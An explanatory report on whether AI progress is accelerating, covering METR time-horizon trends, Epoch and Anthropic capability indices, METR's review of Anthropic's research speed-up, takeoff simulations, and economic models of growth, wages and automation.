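METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. In January 2026, it put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, the latter equivalent to 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the curve has the same exponential shape at 80% reliability, although the horizons are shorter.

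The doubling times in the last three rows of the table keep falling, as they would in super-exponential growth, but the last fall could be noise. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, the latest doubling time was about eight months, longer than the average since 2019. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was less than six weeks.

Time horizons became even harder to measure later in 2026. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and a very good model completes nearly all of them, leaving too few failures to place the fitted curve precisely. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. To follow the trend further, METR needs longer tasks and people to spend weeks completing them.

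The tasks also leave out much of ordinary work, since they are mostly software tasks with clear goals and results that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions how realistic they are. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, which considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Both views can be right, because other benchmarks have the same weakness and usually cover a narrower range of difficulty.

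### A step up in 2024

The research group Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures. On three of them, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

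Epoch AI does not claim that reasoning itself caused the change. Around the same time, companies also began to use much more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. For any single measure, several other accelerating curves fitted well too.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. An update with data to September 2026 puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. These rates are too close to show any further acceleration.

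A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the factors behind it. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold improvement in efficiency every year. Under super-exponential growth, the line would keep getting steeper. The line for public models has bent once in about two and a half years.

### A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months

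The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would be able to take over programming. In one version of its forecast, horizons grow super-exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and about 3.65, and all the doublings together take

4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon then becomes infinite, meaning that the model succeeds at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length, though its ability may still be finite.

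Supporters of the curve expect AI's horizon to double faster and faster, even if AI learns skills at a steady rate, because each doubling should require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. A ten-day project requires few skills that a one-day project does not, whereas an hour's work may require many that a six-minute job does not. But this argument concerns the scale used to measure progress and gives no reason to think that AI will learn useful skills any sooner. A rising horizon curve could therefore overstate how fast AI is becoming useful for research.

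In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the super-exponential curve's forecast hardly depends on how good AI is at the start. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach tasks that take a person a full working year in about 31 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, would take about 41 months. The difference is so small because the curve fits an unlimited number of doublings into its last few months.

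titotal also objected that the curve does not fit the past. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, earlier doublings must have been longer. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025 and running the curve backward, AI would have had GPT-2's two-second horizon in mid-2017. GPT-2 came out about a year and a half after that, so real progress was faster than the curve implies.

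The revised model includes some of titotal's corrections. The defence of possible super-exponential growth rests mainly on a judgement about the skills that longer tasks require, which a fit to past horizons cannot settle. This is a fair reason to consider such a curve, but it leaves the 10% figure, and so the 45 months, without much support from data.

Their later model ties the shrinkage to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, rather than to the calendar. It sets how much the additional effective compute needed to double the horizon shrinks or grows from one doubling to the next. When effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, horizons grow super-exponentially if this requirement shrinks and more slowly over time if it grows. The model also calculates how fast effective compute rises, including the effect of AI that helps with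 research. A slowdown in chip purchases can therefore delay an infinite horizon, which it could not do on the original curve.

The first year of data does not settle whether the original curve or a constant doubling time fits better. From February 2025 to February 2026, the original curve implies an almost eightfold rise in the horizon, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies about sixfold. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's models rose faster than both predictions, at least twelvefold, from about an hour or slightly less to 12 hours. Their 80% horizon rose more slowly than both, about fourfold, from a quarter of an hour to an hour.

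### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a second acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. It includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, which put it about five months ahead of that trend.

The size of the speed-up depended on where Anthropic put the bend in the trend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose 4.3-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have produced a gain that Anthropic could not repeat.

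METR had much more evidence when it worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

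METR judges overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If AECI points work like Epoch's, gaining twice as many points a year squares the yearly growth factor, so improvements once equivalent to a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would now be equivalent to a hundredfold gain.

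This result depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. As Zvi explains, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models rule this out.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5-fold or more but did not find a sustained doubling. Its estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7-fold. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 therefore describe roughly the same change using different data, rather than a speed that rose over the autumn.

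### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the main alternative explanation Todd had raised. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, "perhaps ≈80%" (quoted by Noahpinion). If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and AI's share has grown since.

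Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic took METR's full report of about 100 pages and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

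METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes understated changes in what models can do in the real world. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints this part of METR's report in German.

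Anthropic's old trend of 15.5 points a year was close to the 14 or 15 on Epoch's index for the whole industry, which gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ.

The result surprised METR's researchers, who had expected diminishing returns and a dependence on compute to make a large acceleration difficult without a remarkable increase in other inputs. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's researchers still disagree among themselves about how to interpret the evidence.

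### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

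METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in its May review of an Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview. Under the test it proposes, such a gain would mean that the company was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in return for four hours of work from every employee in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

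Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it can exaggerate gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR (2026) estimated the resulting gain in researchers' total output, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold. The other formulas METR tried also gave more than twofold gains.

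Workers elsewhere report smaller gains and expect them to grow more slowly. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Their median estimate of the increase in speed was threefold. Speed probably overstates the gain in value, because the extra tasks people finish can be worth less than their main ones.

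The polls and the index could both be right. If labour makes up a third of research costs and its elasticity of substitution with compute is 1, a 12-fold rise in researchers' productivity would multiply research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. A fourfold rise would multiply it by about 1.6. A doubling of the company's pace is therefore compatible with very large productivity gains for individual researchers, though it does not confirm them.

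Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Zvi cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027.

The automation index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast research goes. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI help with the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are still small. The index also cannot exceed 100%, so its steep rise must eventually flatten, whatever happens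 to the pace of research.

The table shows who produces each measure.

| Measure | Where the numbers come from | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's own tests | Doubling about every four months, unreadable above 16 hours |
| ECI | Epoch AI, from benchmarks of public models | 14–16 points a year, steady since 2024 |
| AECI | Anthropic's scores, which METR analysed | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
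| R&D Automation Index | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Staff productivity | Informal polls at Anthropic | About 12-fold |

Most of the evidence for the recent acceleration comes from company data, while the two outside measures either show a steady pace or can no longer be read. The company data could still be right, because Epoch's index follows the best public model from any company and so would miss gains in models that Anthropic has not released. At its new rate, Anthropic gained about 13 points more in a year than it would have on its old trend. If it releases models of that quality and the gains carry over to Epoch's benchmarks, Epoch's index should soon accelerate too.

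### Naam's case that the pace has not kept climbing

Naam published his argument in September 2026, before METR's report. Noahpinion, which carried it as a guest post, summarises four points:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress would therefore need exponentially more compute and money.
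- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of acceleration.

The writer Theo Jaffee similarly concluded from OpenAI's data that AI cannot yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks.

METR's report weakens Naam's last point. The rate has risen for Anthropic at least, though the data showing this were not public when he wrote. His reading still holds for public models, since Epoch's index has climbed at about the same pace for two years. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, adds that companies use their own AI with perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. A model that looks like a modest research assistant to the public could therefore do far more inside the company that built it.

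Naam's first point is compatible with METR's findings, because people can work much faster with AI that handles only short pieces of research. The point matters more for future progress, because a company cannot save more time on a task than people now spend on it. Further acceleration therefore depends on giving AI longer and less well-defined tasks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that to happen soon. In Noahpinion's account, he compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI improves fastest when it can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers can be checked, and that AI research allows this. He also estimates that an automated researcher, working around the clock and ten times as fast as a person, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week.

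His comparison fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A mathematician can check a proof with very little computing, but full-scale tests of pre-training need so many chips that researchers who think 50 times as fast would spend most of their time waiting for results. METR saw no sign that a lack of chips would hold research back in this way in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. So the past year's doubling doesn't settle Naam's second and third points, because diminishing returns could just as easily set in after a large gain.

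### What two more years of data would show

The recent acceleration could be a one-off step, a change to a faster exponential, or the start of super-exponential growth. The table shows how much the time horizon would rise in each case. After a one-off step, the doubling time returns to seven months. On the faster exponential, it stays at four months. In the super-exponential case, it starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 curve.

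| Months from now | One-off step | Faster exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 18 | 5.9-fold | 23-fold | 51-fold |
| 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold | 415-fold |

The super-exponential horizon would become infinite after 40 months, but for the first year it is almost the same as the faster exponential. Even after two years, the two differ by a factor of 6.5, which is less than the 13-fold width of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer tasks would reduce the error but would be very hard to build. Starting from 16 hours, the three horizons would reach about one month, six months and three years of full-time work after two years, and nobody can time many people on three-year tasks.

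AECI could be used to tell a one-off step from a faster exponential sooner. After a one-off step, its growth would fall back to about 15 points a year, whereas a faster exponential would keep it near 29. Within a year the difference would be about 14 points, more than twice the gap that first drew attention to Mythos. Telling a faster exponential from super-exponential growth would take longer. If the yearly gain rose by a quarter each year, from 29 points to 36 and then 45, the index would be only about 7 points higher after one year than if it had kept gaining 29 points a year, but 23 points higher after two. One unusually good model could produce a 7-point gap, but a 23-point gap would take several in a row.

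The cause of the acceleration also affects what to expect. A new training method, like those that arrived in 2024, can raise the pace once without making it keep rising. If AI's help with research is responsible, the pace should rise again as the models improve, unless diminishing returns or a shortage of compute cancel the gain. If growth in the AECI settled at 29 points a year while Claude took over more of the research, that would be evidence that these limits were already cancelling the gain.

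A line that kept getting steeper would not show that growth was singular. According to Ord, singular growth also requires the generation time to shrink toward zero, and benchmark scores do not measure that time. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training one or two months apart, but the company may have trained them in parallel, so these gaps may not be generation times. To measure the generation time, Anthropic would have to record how long one model's improvements to research take to reach a successor, and how long that successor then takes to start doing research.

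## Simulations of an AI-driven acceleration

To get a date from a growth equation, modellers must supply starting values, and for AI most of these are uncertain. They therefore run the same equations thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a range they consider plausible. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of dates and speeds instead of a single forecast. It covers only the uncertainty that the modellers have put into the ranges, so more runs do not correct a range that is too narrow or an equation that is wrong.

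### Computing power as the starting point

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) began the current line of simulations. In its model, AI can do a larger share of economic tasks as effective compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) rises. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

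Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. The result depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation. He guessed that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much, but nobody has measured the gap because no AI system can yet do all cognitive tasks. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take 2.7 years to cross, and a million-fold gap would take 4.1 years.

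Epoch AI's *GATE* also bases AI progress on computing power, but it includes a fuller model of the economy. Davidson's model largely follows assumed trends in AI spending, whereas GATE calculates investment by weighing its cost against the later benefits. In GATE, full automation is so valuable that very large spending on AI is worthwhile well before most of the benefits arrive. Much faster growth follows.

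That result depends on investors foreseeing what will happen. Real companies do not know how much computing power full automation needs, or whether they would keep the profits. If they invested less for these reasons, automation would come later. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive, but these do not represent doubt about whether the investment will pay off.

### How far software could go on its own

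In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They estimated a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

The simulation has three main uncertain inputs:

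- the initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over, from 2-fold to 32-fold
- the returns to research, r, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace

The first year can be very fast even if r is below 1. If AI took over software research and immediately made it 20 times as fast, progress could slow down from then on and still amount to several years' worth in the first year. The 60% figure therefore measures how much progress would happen quickly, not the chance that progress would keep accelerating.

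The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends strongly on the third input. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 16 years away, two-fifths of the runs cannot reach ten years of progress, no matter how fast progress is. Extending the range to 26 years would halve that share.

The limits are also the least certain of the three inputs. In a discussion of *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the simulation's creators called the estimates of these limits especially speculative. He said they came from asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. He also accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

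### A model with 33 inputs

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate models behind AI 2027 with one that covers both when AI takes over AI research and how fast it improves afterwards. It has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding in AI research. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In the third, automated research speeds up progress until AI reaches superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

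The model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier AI 2027 model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

The date of full coding automation depends most on how the extra effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. One run of the model's online version gave 2042 when every doubling needed the same amount of extra effective compute.

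METR's alternative has 8 inputs instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. METR says that more complex models can be more accurate, but also more sensitive to their assumptions and more likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. It prefers to start from direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research, though these also have problems, as the conflicting figures from Anthropic show.

### Anthropic's $44 trillion scenario

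In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that the singularity had begun. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that he described a "singularity-esque" scenario in which American GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 43% in four years, or about 9.4% a year, although the article describes it as nearly 50%.

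The scenario comes from a working paper by Anthropic's economists, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They compare three sets of assumptions and give no probabilities for them. The table shows the values for the start of 2030. Its GDP figures are in 2025 prices and come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* "Tasks" means the work people did in 2024, weighted by pay.

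| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 1.35-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.5% | 16.7% |

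In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 10% a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, for a total increase of 40%. Growth averages about 7.6% a year for the first two and a half years and reaches 16.7% in the final year. The paper gives 15.4% for that year because it measures growth in logarithms. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year and reach about $33.5 trillion by the start of 2030.

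Higher productivity, at 13% above its path without AI, directly accounts for less than half of the extra output. Automation also raises the return on capital, so investors supply 56% more of it. In the model, a 1% rise in the return brings in 3% more capital. Korinek and colleagues chose this fairly high value because companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise money for them worldwide.

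Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Clark said AI would do almost all knowledge-based tasks in this scenario. In the working paper, people use AI for about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025, and AI does nine-tenths of those on its own.

Korinek and colleagues point out that this model cannot produce a singularity, despite Clark's description. A richer economy spends more on research, but the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Physical tasks hold research back, ideas get harder to find, and a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. Better ideas also don't improve the AI in this model.

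The productivity figures that the economists chose at the start already include any gains from AI improving itself. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. The scenario therefore explores what self-improving AI might do to the economy but provides no evidence that AI will improve itself. Some outside economists who reviewed the paper thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

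The steep growth near 2030 comes partly from the assumption that both the share of tasks AI could do and the share for which people use it follow S-curves. Multiplying the two gives AI 7% of all tasks at the start of 2028, 17% in 2029 and 30% in 2030. The scenario ends there, but the same curves would give 42% in 2031 and 51% in 2032, and they can never exceed the 62% of tasks that are cognitive. AI's share rises by 13 percentage points in 2029, 12 in 2030 and 9 in 2031. Because the scenario ends close to the point where the spread of AI stops accelerating, its last year of growth is a poor basis for projecting growth in the 2030s.

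The next table shows which assumptions in the paper's equations matter most by changing one input of the extreme scenario at a time. It leaves out the full model's extra unemployment, so its first figure is 43% instead of the published 32%.

| Change to the extreme scenario | GDP in 2030, above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Productivity gain of 1.6-fold instead of 2.2-fold | 35% |
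| A 1% higher return brings in 1% more capital instead of 3% | 29% |
| People use AI for 40% of the work it could do, instead of 60% | 26% |

Slower adoption has the largest effect of the three. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek points out that even an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, and Clark says he expects AI to become extremely good but to enter the economy more slowly. The $44 trillion scenario requires both fast progress and fast adoption.

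### How the models keep growth finite

| Model | What limits growth | Input with a large effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Ideas get harder to find, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest | Gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation |
| *GATE* | Ideas get harder to find, and fast investment costs more | Expected benefits of automation |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | A ceiling on software efficiency | Distance to the ceiling |
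| AI Futures Model | Ideas get harder to find, and experiments need chips | Compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon |
| Anthropic's scenarios | S-curves with fixed maximums, and an end date of 2030 | Speed of adoption |

A ceiling eventually stops growth, however strong the feedback, while adjustment costs mostly delay it. If ideas don't get harder to find fast enough to outweigh the feedback, the modeller must add another limit or stop the simulation before the singular time.

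These models also tend to leave out the generation time, so the simulated feedback can run faster than any company could train and test a new system. Ord argues that the economic approach therefore makes singular growth look easier to achieve than it is.

Simulations are most useful for working out what a set of beliefs implies. Someone who expects AI to do half of all cognitive work by 2030, but also expects economic growth to stay near 2%, has to explain why that much automation wouldn't raise growth. Simulations also show which measurements would narrow a forecast most, but they cannot supply those measurements.

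Agreement between these models is weak evidence that they are right, because they share assumptions and some of the same people built them. Davidson helped build two of the five, and he and Korinek worked on the 2026 model of research sectors that speed each other up. Most of the models also use Jones's idea production function, so an error in it would affect several forecasts in the same direction.

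### How to run a stress test

A stress test assumes that the feedback has started and asks how fast growth could become. The steps are:

1. **Choose the loop.** State what improves what, and what stays fixed. A loop in which AI improves software on existing chips can turn much faster than one that includes building chip factories.
2. **Set the generation time and its floor.** Estimate how long one turn of the loop takes now and the shortest time it could ever take.
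3. **Add a bottleneck.** Decide how much of the work does not get faster, such as safety tests, full-scale training runs or decisions by people.
4. **Add a ceiling.** Choose how far the quantity can rise before it runs into a limit.
5. **Draw the uncertain inputs at random and run the model many times.** Report the distribution of peak growth rates as well as dates.

This invented example uses eight equally likely runs in place of thousands of random ones. Each turn of the loop doubles the efficiency of AI software, and the first takes 12 months. Part of the work, taking 5% or 25% of those 12 months, never gets faster. The rest takes 10% or 30% less time on each turn than the one before. No turn can take less than a month, and growth stops when efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold or a million-fold.

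| Time saved per turn | Work that never gets faster | Ceiling | Years to a 1,000-fold rise | Largest rise in any 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1,000-fold | 7.4 | 3.5-fold |
| 10% | 25% | Million-fold | 7.4 | 6.8-fold |
| 10% | 5% | 1,000-fold | 6.7 | 4.7-fold |
| 10% | 5% | Million-fold | 6.7 | 28-fold |
| 30% | 25% | 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10-fold |
| 30% | 25% | Million-fold | 4.9 | 16-fold |
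| 30% | 5% | 1,000-fold | 3.6 | 68-fold |
| 30% | 5% | Million-fold | 3.6 | 3,400-fold |

The dates of the 1,000-fold rise differ by only a factor of two, while the largest yearly rises differ by a factor of almost 1,000. A forecast that gave only dates would make these futures look much more alike than they are. The mean of the largest yearly rises is also misleading. It is about 450-fold, almost entirely because of the last run, but half of the runs stay at or below 10-fold. Reporting the median and the extremes avoids this problem.

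Peak growth also depends on the period over which it is measured. In the second-to-last run, the final turn takes just over a month, at a rate equivalent to about 2,600-fold growth a year. But the run hits its ceiling at that point, so efficiency never rises more than 68-fold in any actual year. The length of the final turn still matters to a company that has to approve each new system, because the company would have only that long between decisions.

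The same example can test a rule requiring each turn of the loop to take at least three months. Efficiency could then rise no more than 16-fold in a year, even in the most extreme run, and the rule would delay the 1,000-fold rise by at most seven months. It would change nothing in the five runs whose largest yearly rise is already below 16-fold.

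## Wages, supply limits and deliberate slowdowns during rapid growth

Growth equations for AI usually describe the technology and leave out how people respond to it. As growth accelerates, workers lose or change jobs, suppliers run short, and companies or governments may try to slow it down. A modeller can add each response as a positive feedback, which speeds growth up, or a negative one, which slows it. By late 2026, only some of these feedbacks had appeared outside models.

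| Interaction | Effect on growth | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall as machines take over tasks | Slows automation, because people become cheaper to employ | Models only, for the economy as a whole |
| Lost wages reduce spending | Slows growth if owners neither spend nor invest their gains | Models only |
| Profits from AI pay for more chips and data centres | Speeds growth | Observed |
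| Chips or electricity run short | Slows growth until new plants open | Observed for memory chips |
| Companies pause work on AI | Slows growth after a delay | Observed, for weeks at a time |
| Governments force a slower pace | Slows growth after a longer delay | Models only |

### Wages that rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a frontier that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do every task.

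Automation raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. If there are ten units of capital for each worker and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2), wages rise almost sevenfold by the time machines do 82% of tasks. By 91%, wages have fallen back to their starting level, although output is 11 times as high. People then work alongside machines on tasks that either could do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

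This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and labour becomes scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to the values in their simulations, where capital grows by 18% a year in the long run if machines can do nearly everything. It assumes that there are always some tasks machines cannot do.

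| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a sharp fall |

If capital can grow by 18% a year, faster automation raises wages faster until the share of tasks done by humans is falling by 9% a year. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share has fallen by about 1.7% a year in American business since 1950, well below 9%. But capital growth of 18% is a generous assumption. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, wages would grow fastest when the human share fell by 2% a year, and would stop growing when it fell by 4%.

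If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
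| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Two additions to the model change these results in opposite directions. If a fixed resource such as minerals takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because capital can no longer grow fast enough. If machines also do research, output can become infinite in finite time, and wages rise with it, although labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them, so it is unclear from the model whether wages would rise or fall near a singularity.

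In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but it would eventually lose almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

### Firms that automate away their customers

Falling wages leave workers with less to spend, and firms depend on that spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether firms that foresaw this would stop replacing workers. In their model, identical firms sell to the same customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the wages it saves but bears only part of the lost sales, because its rivals bear the rest.

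Suppose seven firms pay people $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Automating the task saves a firm $70 but reduces the industry's sales by $35, after allowing for the income that displaced workers recover and for what they would have spent elsewhere. Each firm loses a seventh of that, or $5. The cost of adapting the business to AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone counts only its own $5 loss, so it automates until the adaptation cost reaches $65, which covers 65% of its tasks. If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%.

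The general formula for the gap is

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task, N is the number of firms, and k is how steeply the cost of adapting to AI rises. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and have no gap. More competition therefore weakens a negative feedback that would otherwise restrain automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating the task causes rivals. In the example, a $30 tax reduces automation to 35%. A tax on profits or a universal basic income would leave the saving per task unchanged, so firms would automate just as much. A voluntary agreement would be unstable. If four of the seven firms limited automation together, they would choose 50%, but each could earn more by leaving the agreement.

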